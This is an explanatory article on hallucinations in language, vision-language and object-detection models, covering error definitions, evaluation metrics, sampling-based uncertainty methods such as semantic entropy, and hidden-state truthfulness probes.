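# Hallucination detection in language models and object hallucination in vision detectors

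## What is a hallucination, and how is a hallucination detector scored?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output that a system presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the source or image it should be based on. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, hallucinate when they state an invented fact. Object detectors, the vision models that draw labelled boxes around the things in a photograph, hallucinate when they draw a box around something that isn't there. Vision-language models take in images and text and write text, so they can make both kinds of error. A hallucination detector is any method that flags such outputs, and should not be confused with an object detector, which is one of the systems that hallucinate.

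In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had the favourable meaning of filling in plausible detail, for instance to sharpen a blurry photograph. Machine translation researchers later used it for fluent translations with no connection to the source sentence, and this unfavourable sense spread to summaries, chatbot answers, image captions and object detection. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) uses "object hallucination" for non-existent or incorrect objects in both captions and object detection. However, captioning systems and object detectors work quite differently, and the differences determine what evidence a hallucination detector can use.

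### How the three systems produce their output

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Someone who runs the model can inspect the probabilities and hidden states as well as the text. A high probability means only that the token fits the kind of text the model learned from, so the resulting statement may still be false.

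In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Nothing in the wording of the answers showed that they were guesses.

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("dog", "car") and a confidence score. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-stage design. In the first stage, a network turns the image into a grid of features and evaluates nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each of roughly 2,400 grid positions, which makes more than 20,000 candidates for one image. Each candidate gets an objectness score, which estimates how likely the region is to contain an object rather than background. In practice, "object" means any of the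 classes labelled in the training data. The few hundred highest-scoring candidates go on to a second stage, which *Fast R-CNN* (2015) had introduced. This stage computes a probability for each class and for background, and adjusts the corners of the box. Finally, the software removes low-confidence boxes and near-duplicates.

Single-stage object detectors skip the proposal step and predict boxes and classes in one pass. The best-known family is YOLO, named after *You Only Look Once* (2015). YOLO models remain the most widely deployed real-time object detectors in industry, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), a paper on a recent member of the family. In the original version, a box's score is the product of the probability that an object is present, the expected overlap between the predicted box and the true one, and the probability of the class given that there is an object. Values of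 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of 0.68. A middling score can therefore reflect doubt about whether an object is there, where it is, or what it is. A third design, from *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), outputs a fixed number of predictions, well above the usual number of objects in an image. Training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction and teaches the model to label the rest "no object". All these designs score many more candidates than there are objects, so every image offers many chances for a false alarm.

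*Hallucination In Object Detection* (Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert, 2021) gives examples from photographs of bicycles, some of which lacked parts. On a bicycle with no front wheel, Faster R-CNN drew a box labelled as the front wheel roughly where the wheel would have been. A YOLO model did the same for a missing saddle.

Vision-language models usually combine an image encoder with a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for tokens, so that the picture and question form one sequence, and the model writes its answer token by token. If the picture shows a table laid with plates and knives, and the model writes "plates, knives and forks", the forks are a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes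 two ways this can happen. Expectations learned from text can override the picture, or the visual part of the model can misread it. In both cases the error is a word in a sentence, with no bounding box or objectness score.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is agreement with facts about the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the supplied source or image. An answer can have one without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the text. If the model had copied 2001 from the text, its answer would have been faithful but factually wrong.

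Which of these counts as the hallucination depends on the task. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would object because the answer contradicts the passage, but someone testing general knowledge might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what it treats as the truth (a document, a database, the real world) and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Published definitions differ on this point. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which excludes answers that are true but unfaithful to the source. Ji and colleagues include such answers, because they define faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in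 Large Language Models*, concludes that the field still has no agreed quantitative definition, so two published hallucination rates may measure different things.

A second distinction is between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Ji and colleagues use the example of a news article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. If a summary gives the year as 2021, the error is an intrinsic hallucination. Adding that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine would be an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentions China, though the claim may well be true.

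Some recent papers have changed the meaning of "extrinsic" to "in conflict with the training data or with outside reality". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "the Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", about an animal that never existed. Kalai and colleagues also use the newer sense, and their example of an intrinsic hallucination involves no source document. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the prompt shows that there is only one. A true addition to a summary is an extrinsic hallucination in the older sense but not in the newer one. A hallucination detector can find a contradiction of the source using only the source, but to catch an invented tiger it needs outside knowledge or some sign of uncertainty in the model.

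### Invented objects, wrong labels and misplaced boxes

Object detectors make several kinds of false detection, and telling them apart requires a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 5 pixels, they share 50 square pixels and together cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. With an offset of 2 pixels, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object.

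*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for error analysis, sorts an object detector's errors by IoU, the overlap between a predicted box and a real object. A box with the wrong class but an overlap of 0.5 or more is mislabelled. A box with the right class but an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 is badly placed. A box whose overlap with every real object is 0.1 or less is a background error, meaning the detector has invented an object. Further categories cover duplicates, boxes with both the wrong class and a poor position, and missed objects. A cat labelled "dog" is also a false output, and some authors count it as a hallucination, but it is worth separating from an invented object because the detector has responded to something real.

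Invented objects can make up nearly all of a detector's errors. Adeniji, Obasi and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLO model to find malaria parasites in blood-smear images in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*. At a low confidence threshold, the model drew 4,059 boxes, of which 2,080 were right. Of the 1,979 false boxes, 1,883 lay on background and 96 were badly placed. The model had only one class, so it could not assign a wrong label. A second model, also trained to find white blood cells, had no wrong labels among its 2,449 false boxes either. Confidence only partly separated true boxes from false ones, averaging 0.45 for true boxes and 0.26 for false ones in the first model.

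These counts are reliable only if the human labels are complete, and often they aren't. Adeniji and colleagues suspect that some of their "background" boxes mark real early-stage parasites that nobody had annotated. Bolya and colleagues examined the 100 most confident background errors of one object detector on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and attributed 50 of them to bad annotations. Some doughnuts had no label, and other cases were matters of opinion, such as whether a mannequin is a person. The same problem arises with vision-language models. *DASH* (2025), which presents a system that searches for images on which such models report absent objects, could not settle whether a picture of a referee contains "soccer". It is therefore worth checking the picture before counting what looks like a confident hallucination in vision.

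### Boxes, answers, sentences, claims or words

Each box that an object detector outputs is a separate claim, such as "there is a wheel here", with its own score, so a hallucination detector for vision can judge boxes one at a time. Text has no such natural unit. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company had revenue of $2.1 billion and missed expectations, but the summary states that the company "exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion". The sentence as a whole is a hallucination, but only one of its two claims is wrong, and the only wrong word is "exceeded".

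Researchers choose the unit to suit the task. A whole answer suits a short factual question. Longer text calls for sentences or claims, but a person or, more often, another language model must first extract the claims, which can introduce errors. RAGTruth, a test set of answers written from retrieved documents, has word-level labels (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026). For vision-language models, *HaloProbe* (2026) judges the tokens that name objects, which are about the closest equivalent in text to a vision detector's bounding boxes.

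The hallucination rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per claim or per answer. If a model gets each claim right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, an answer with ten claims is entirely right only about 60% of the time. Its hallucination rate is therefore 5% per claim but about 40% per answer.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Most hallucination detectors compute a risk score for each output and flag everything above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations. Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

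Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 contain a hallucination. A detector catches 80% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Recall is 80%. Precision is 40 out of 135, about 30%, so about seven in ten flagged answers are actually correct. F1 is 0.43. Precision is low because of the base rate, the share of hallucinations among all outputs. Correct answers outnumber hallucinations 19 to 1, so even though the method flags only a small percentage of correct answers, they outnumber the hallucinations it catches. If half of the 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the same method would flag 400 hallucinations and 50 correct answers, and its precision would be 89%. Many test sets contain a much higher share of hallucinations than ordinary use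 does, so precision on them is higher than it will be for users.

Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. The method classifies 895 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while a method that never flags anything classifies 950 correctly.

The scores also depend on which outcome a paper calls "positive". *HaloProbe* treats correct tokens as the positive class. For the same detector in the table above, that convention gives a precision of 855 out of 865, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 0.94, compared with an F1 of 0.43 when hallucinated tokens are the positive class.

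### AUROC, FPR95 and average precision

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random hallucination gets a higher risk score than a random correct output. Suppose two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucination has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

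AUROC compares one hallucination with one correct output, so it doesn't depend on the base rate of hallucinations. This makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a method with a high AUROC can still have low precision. The method in the table above, scored as a yes-or-no flag with ties counted as half, has an AUROC of 0.85 and a precision of 30%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a method in use runs at a single threshold, where it can raise many false alarms even if its overall ranking is good.

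Research on unfamiliar objects therefore often reports FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. It measures how well a filter removes out-of-distribution (OoD) detections, which are boxes an object detector has drawn around objects of no class in its training data. The tester sets the filter to keep 95% of the genuine detections and measures the share of OoD detections that also pass. With 200 genuine detections and 100 OoD ones, the filter must keep 190 of the genuine ones. If 30 OoD detections also pass, the FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better, and filtering at random gives about 95%. Some papers reverse the measure by setting the threshold to catch 95% of the OoD detections and reporting the share of genuine ones lost. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that studies cite one another while switching between the two versions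 without explanation. Flawed test data can also distort the figure.

Average precision (AP) is the standard accuracy score for object detectors themselves. For one class, the software ranks all boxes by confidence, goes down the list and computes precision and recall after each box. AP is the area under the resulting curve, after a smoothing step that stops precision from rising as recall grows. For example, with two real dogs and three boxes (correct at confidence 0.9, false at 0.8 and correct at 0.6), precision is 1 up to the first dog and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. The mean AP over all classes is mAP, and the COCO version also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

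If the false box's confidence is lowered to 0.3, the boxes for both real dogs rank above it and AP rises to a perfect 1, although the invented dog is still in the output. Kayhan and colleagues object that false detections at low confidence barely affect mAP, and that the field largely overlooked them as a result. AP also requires a confidence score for every box, which vision-language models don't usually supply. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026), which asked such models to locate instruments, therefore counted errors by TIDE's categories instead.

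## Does a language model's uncertainty reveal its fabrications?

Many hallucination detectors for text use a language model's token probabilities, its repeated answers to the same question, or both. The premise is that a model is less certain when it makes something up. These detectors need no reference document or access to hidden states, but some need token probabilities, which companies don't always release. According to *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), companies generally withheld them for the leading closed reasoning models, which left outside researchers with only the text.

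### Scores from a single answer

The most obvious score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. This penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer gets 0.59 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.12, although the model was equally sure of each token. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the logarithms over the number of tokens, L:

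perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ ln p(token) )

Each p is the probability of a token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Both answers above have a perplexity of 1.11. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.41. Perplexity reaches its minimum of 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

Entropy, unlike perplexity, takes account of the tokens that the model could have written instead of the ones it chose. At each position it is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the whole vocabulary, and averaging over positions gives a length-normalised score. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If fifty other tokens share the remaining 0.5 equally, the entropy is 2.65 nats.

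There is some evidence that entropy rises near errors. *Lost in Stories* (2026) examined long stories in which two Qwen3 models had contradicted themselves. The passages with errors had a mean entropy of 1.28, against 1.14 for the whole text in one model and 1.07 in the other. These differences in averages are small, so any entropy threshold must misclassify many passages.

Averaging also obscures doubt about individual tokens. In a twenty-token sentence about a treaty, the year may be the only doubtful token, and the other nineteen will outweigh it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) surveys several methods that give more weight to the tokens that matter for the answer. In the paper's own tests on 1,000 trivia questions with LLaMA-3 8B, one such method, MARS, had an AUROC of 0.763. LARS, which trains a separate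 scoring model on labelled answers, reached 0.861.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) lists several other, more basic ways that entropy can mislead. A model can produce nonsense at low entropy. A trained refusal such as "I don't know" also has low entropy, so it looks like a confident correct answer. On requests for citations the signal reversed, so the paper recommends looking citations up.

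### Asking the model about its own answer

Another option is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. In one method, stated confidence, the prompt tells the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The rating is generated text, so this works with any chatbot. A second method, P(True), requires access to token probabilities. The software shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true".

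P(True) comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In that study, larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format: answers given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. P(True) applied this to open questions by having the model estimate the probability that its own answer was true. The estimates improved when the prompt also included many of the model's own sampled answers, so that disagreement among them could inform the estimate.

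How well stated confidence and P(True) work depends heavily on the model and the task. When Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia but only 0.65 on school mathematics, while P(True) scored 0.77 on trivia and 0.83 on mathematics. With LLaMA-3 8B, both methods did worse on mathematics than on trivia.

### SelfCheckGPT

Sampling tests whether a model gives the same answer again, instead of relying on the model's own assessment of its answer. The software sends the same prompt several times, with tokens chosen partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes its most probable token, so there is nothing to compare. The idea is that a model that has learned a fact will keep returning to it, while a model that is guessing will give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3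 did when it gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes the variation to the lack of a stable underlying belief.

SelfCheckGPT, published in 2023, looks for fabrications in longer texts by comparing a model's answers to the same prompt. The model writes a main answer and then more samples. The software splits the main answer into sentences and compares each one with every sample. A sentence that the samples don't support gets a high risk score.

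The variants differ in how they make the comparison. The similarity variant uses BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. It finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the one under test, averages these similarities over the samples, and subtracts the average from 1. This variant can miss contradictions because two sentences can be very similar and still contradict each other, as in "She was born in Leeds in 1947" and "She was born in Leeds in 1952."

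The entailment variant handles this better. It uses a natural language inference model, a network trained to predict whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and the risk score is the average of these probabilities. If four samples give contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the sentence scores 0.68. Other variants compare word sequences, generate quiz questions about the text, or ask a language model whether the sample supports the sentence.

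In the original experiment, GPT-3 wrote passages about people from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and human annotators judged whether each sentence was factual. SelfCheckGPT separated false sentences from true ones with considerably higher precision across recall levels than scores based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Its scores for whole passages also matched the human ratings more closely. This was important at the time because the method needed only text. A later system, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a comparison that takes much less compute. It counts how often each word of the answer, or a near-synonym, appears in the samples, and raises the risk score for words that are rare there.

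### Semantic entropy

Entropy can also measure disagreement between samples, but only if the software first accounts for paraphrase. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all give the same answer, but an entropy computed over strings counts them as different. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore group the samples by meaning before computing entropy.

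1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by mutual entailment. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. The question matters because "Paris" on its own entails nothing. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of a group.

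The standard version calculates p from the token probabilities of the answers in the group, adjusted for length and rescaled to sum to 1. The "discrete" version, which performed about as well, needs only the answers' text and uses each group's share of the samples as p.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It gives Sydney six times, Canberra three times and Melbourne once, in various wordings.

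| Group | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Canberra | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Semantic entropy | | 0.90 nats |

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum score, 2.30 nats. Ten answers of Canberra would give 0, and so would ten of Sydney, because the formula doesn't account for which answer is right. If six answers had been Canberra and three Sydney, the score would still be 0.90, and a strict threshold would flag a correct answer. The score is also computed once per question, so it is the same whichever of the three cities the user sees.

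Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and mathematical word problems. They used six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

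Longer texts needed an extra stage because two versions of a biography can differ without disagreeing, for example when one starts with the family and the other with the career. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. A language model turned each claim into questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. For each question, they computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the questions to get the claim's risk score. This score had a higher AUROC than both P(True) and a plain request to judge the claim.

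The grouping step also makes mistakes. LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software put the two answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty about a correct answer.

### Refinements, reasoning and open questions

Most later refinements soften the all-or-nothing grouping or change what varies between samples. Kernel language entropy uses degrees of entailment between every pair of answers, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as close. SAR weights tokens and whole answers by their relevance. Semantic density scores a single answer by how many probable samples lie near it in meaning, so Sydney and Melbourne need not share a score. Self-Detection paraphrases the question five times and checks whether the answers change.

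Kang and colleagues ran several of these on the same material. The table gives AUROCs for trivia questions, school mathematics (GSM8K) and long biographies.

| Method | LLaMA-3 8B: trivia | maths | biographies | GPT-4o-mini: trivia | maths | biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
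| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Self-Detection | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The refinements made little difference on trivia. On mathematics with LLaMA-3 8B, SAR was clearly better than semantic entropy, and kernel language entropy was slightly worse. On biographies, every method in the table scored between 0.66 and 0.72, including asking the model for a number. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the drop from trivia to mathematics is large enough to need an explanation.

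One likely reason is that a mathematical problem has many valid solutions. Suppose six of ten samples solve an equation by algebra, four solve it by trial and error, and all ten get 42. Software that groups whole solutions might find two groups and an entropy of 0.67 nats, even though all ten samples agree on the answer. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) avoids this by grouping only the final answers, which gives an entropy of 0. The paper uses the score to pick reliable training examples rather than to flag hallucinations, but the calculation is the same. This method doesn't help with a proof or an essay, which has no short final answer to extract, and it will miss faulty reasoning that happens to end at the right number.

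Entropy within a single chain of reasoning is also hard to interpret. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found spikes in token entropy at the points where chains first went wrong, and higher entropy in the invalid steps that followed. But *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns against judging a step by its entropy alone, because high entropy can reflect either confusion or useful exploration of alternatives, and low entropy can occur when the model has reached the right answer or settled too early on a wrong one.

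Questions with several correct answers cause a similar problem. Asked to name a cause of the First World War, a well-informed model may give a different correct answer each time, and these answers don't entail one another. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticises semantic entropy for treating this variety as uncertainty. It proposes mapping the logical relations between answers, so that only mutually exclusive answers count as conflicting.

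### When the model repeats the same fabrication

All these are false alarms, or at least noise. Missed fabrications are more serious. Sampling can only catch a fabrication that varies between answers, and some don't. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, drew ten answers per question from LLaMA-3 8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so their semantic entropy was 0, the same as for a fact the model has learned perfectly.

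In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same wrong thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. If that trend continues, sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors.

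They then measured AUROC separately for the two kinds of error, using four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy collapses because it measures variation, and Tan and colleagues selected errors with no variation. Correct answers vary a little, so they can even get higher risk scores than these errors, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The other two rows are more informative because how the errors were defined doesn't force those methods to fail. They also got worse, so switching from sampling to token probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and some of these errors would probably have started to vary at 1.

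Combining signals doesn't necessarily help either. CoCoA, another method in Kang and colleagues' survey, multiplies the improbability of an answer by its average disagreement with the samples. If the samples all agree with the answer, the score is 0, however improbable the answer was.

Farquhar and colleagues had anticipated this objection by claiming to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. They exclude misconceptions learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that training has rewarded, because they say these have different causes and need different remedies. They also argue that their scores understate how well the method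 works, because the tests counted every wrong answer as a target, including kinds the method was never meant to catch. The method still beat a trained classifier that could in principle catch those other kinds, so they infer that confabulations make up much of the total.

That is a fair account of the method's purpose, and the inference was reasonable for the models they tested. It is less reassuring to users, who can't tell from a low score whether the model has learned the fact or a mistake. The inference may also be becoming outdated, given what Tan and colleagues found about larger models.

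*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies errors by whether rewording the question or changing the sampling settings ever produces the right answer. It reserves "confabulation" for errors that survive every rewording, which is nearly the reverse of the 2024 usage, although Gal is an author of both papers. By the newer definition, the sotorasib error isn't a confabulation, because the model sometimes answers correctly. Persistent errors also aren't always self-consistent. If a model gives ten different birthdays and never the right one, semantic entropy will easily detect the error.

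They tested two models on trivia and other short factual questions. When the prompts demanded an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent, meaning that rewording did not fix them. Seven uncertainty-based methods missed about a third of these errors, the same as for errors that rewording could fix. When the prompts allowed "I don't know", persistent errors fell to 4% of the wrong or uncertain responses, because the models admitted uncertainty in most of those cases. The methods missed an average of 50% of the remaining persistent errors, though results varied widely between methods.

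The detection methods gave their highest risk scores to responses that already expressed uncertainty. A test that counts every "I don't know" as a hallucination therefore overstates how useful the methods are, since the user has already been warned. Allowing the model to abstain removed most of the persistent errors before any hallucination detector ran, which suggests trying this simpler remedy first.

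Li and colleagues tried to make repeated fabrications vary by fine-tuning models on several wordings of each correct answer. The models' wording became more varied on all questions, but on questions they got wrong, the meaning tended to vary too. With LLaMA-3 8B, the best variant of the method raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.778 to 0.816 on trivia and from 0.705 to 0.759 on SQuAD. Not all of the gain came from the varied wording. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best variant raised the trivia AUROC from 0.732 to 0.839, but ordinary fine-tuning on single answers reached 0.803.

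A second model's answers provide another source of variation. Llama 3.1 70B made self-consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Two models trained on the same popular misconception will still agree, but most of these errors seem to be specific to one model.

### The cost of extra samples

Sampling ten answers instead of one takes roughly ten times the generation work. Studies that compare samples from two models use 10 to 20 extra generations per question, which Tan and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use. Grouping ten answers by meaning then takes 18 entailment checks if they all agree (nine pairs, each checked in both directions) and up to 90 if they all differ. The biography experiment required at least 450 extra answers to check 150 claims.

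Some of the time and computation needed to sample and group answers can be saved. Li and colleagues generated nine samples in a single batch, which reduces waiting time more than computation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a small entailment model instead of a large language model to group the answers, although they preferred GPT-3.5 for its agreement with human raters. Avoiding repeated sampling saves the most. Kang and colleagues describe probes that learn to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer.

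## Do a language model's internal states reveal its fabrications?

A language model computes hidden states for every token it reads or writes, so a hallucination detector that uses them adds little computation and usually needs only one answer from the model. But the detector needs access to those hidden states, which companies don't give to users of their closed chatbots. Most detectors of this kind use a probe, a small classifier trained to separate the hidden states of false text from those of true text.

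A language model may internally represent a sentence as false even though it has just written it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, offer one reason, which is that a model can't take back a token once it has written it. Their example is the sentence "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger." Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so the model had no correct way to finish the sentence after writing "the republic of".

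### A supervised probe, step by step

Azaria and Mitchell's method, SAPLMA, has four steps.

1. Collect labelled statements. They built 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Most came from tables: "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and a value from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".
2. Record hidden states. Each sentence goes through the language model, and the software saves the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer. In OPT-6.7B and LLaMA 2 7B, the two models they tested, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
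3. Train a classifier on the saved numbers and the labels. SAPLMA uses a small neural network with three hidden layers.
4. Score new text. A new sentence goes through the same language model, and the classifier converts its hidden state into a probability that the sentence is true.

Many later probes are linear, which makes step 3 simpler. They compute a probability p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. For example, p is 0.88 when w·h + b is 2, and 0.12 when it is −2.

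Azaria and Mitchell always tested the classifier on a topic they had left out of its training. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% with OPT and 83% with LLaMA 2, compared with about 50% for guessing. With LLaMA 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to label a sentence itself, its accuracy was only 54%. The same classifier trained on vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, also scored 54%, so the wording of the sentences probably didn't reveal the labels.

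The probe was less accurate on text that a model had written itself. On 245 sentences by OPT, about half of them true, it reached 64% accuracy using the best layer. It labelled roughly 70% of the sentences true, and using some of the sentences to set a stricter threshold raised accuracy to 71%. GPT-4, a stronger model, reached 84% on the same sentences when asked directly whether they were true.

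### Which layer and which token?

SAPLMA worked best at layer 20 of 32 in OPT and layer 16 in LLaMA 2. The last layer was 6 percentage points worse in OPT and 12 points worse in LLaMA 2. The usual explanation is that early layers process low-level features of the text, while the last layers prepare the next token. But layer 28 did best on sentences that OPT generated, and Azaria and Mitchell had no good explanation for this. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) found that later layers were generally better for answers of a few words, while middle layers were more often best for full sentences.

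Researchers can choose the layer by measurement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) picks the layer with the highest ratio of variance between true and false statements to variance within each group. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, instead fixes its layers in advance, at 60% to 85% of the way through each network.

Probes read the last token by default because its hidden state can draw on the whole answer. In a long answer, though, that token may be a full stop far from the claim being checked. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) therefore uses a language model to extract the short answer and then looks for its tokens in the text. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies on the east coast", the probe would read the tokens of "Sydney". According to a summary of that work in *Not One Belief* (2026), the signal is concentrated in these answer tokens.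 *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) drops the extraction step and learns which tokens to read while it trains the detector.

### Avoiding hand-made labels

Labelling takes the most work, and each new language model needs its own probe. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MIND, a method that gets its labels from Wikipedia. MIND cuts an article off just before a named entity and has the model continue the text. It labels the continuation correct if it starts with the missing name, and a hallucination if the name doesn't appear at all. These labels are rough, because a continuation can be true without mentioning that name.

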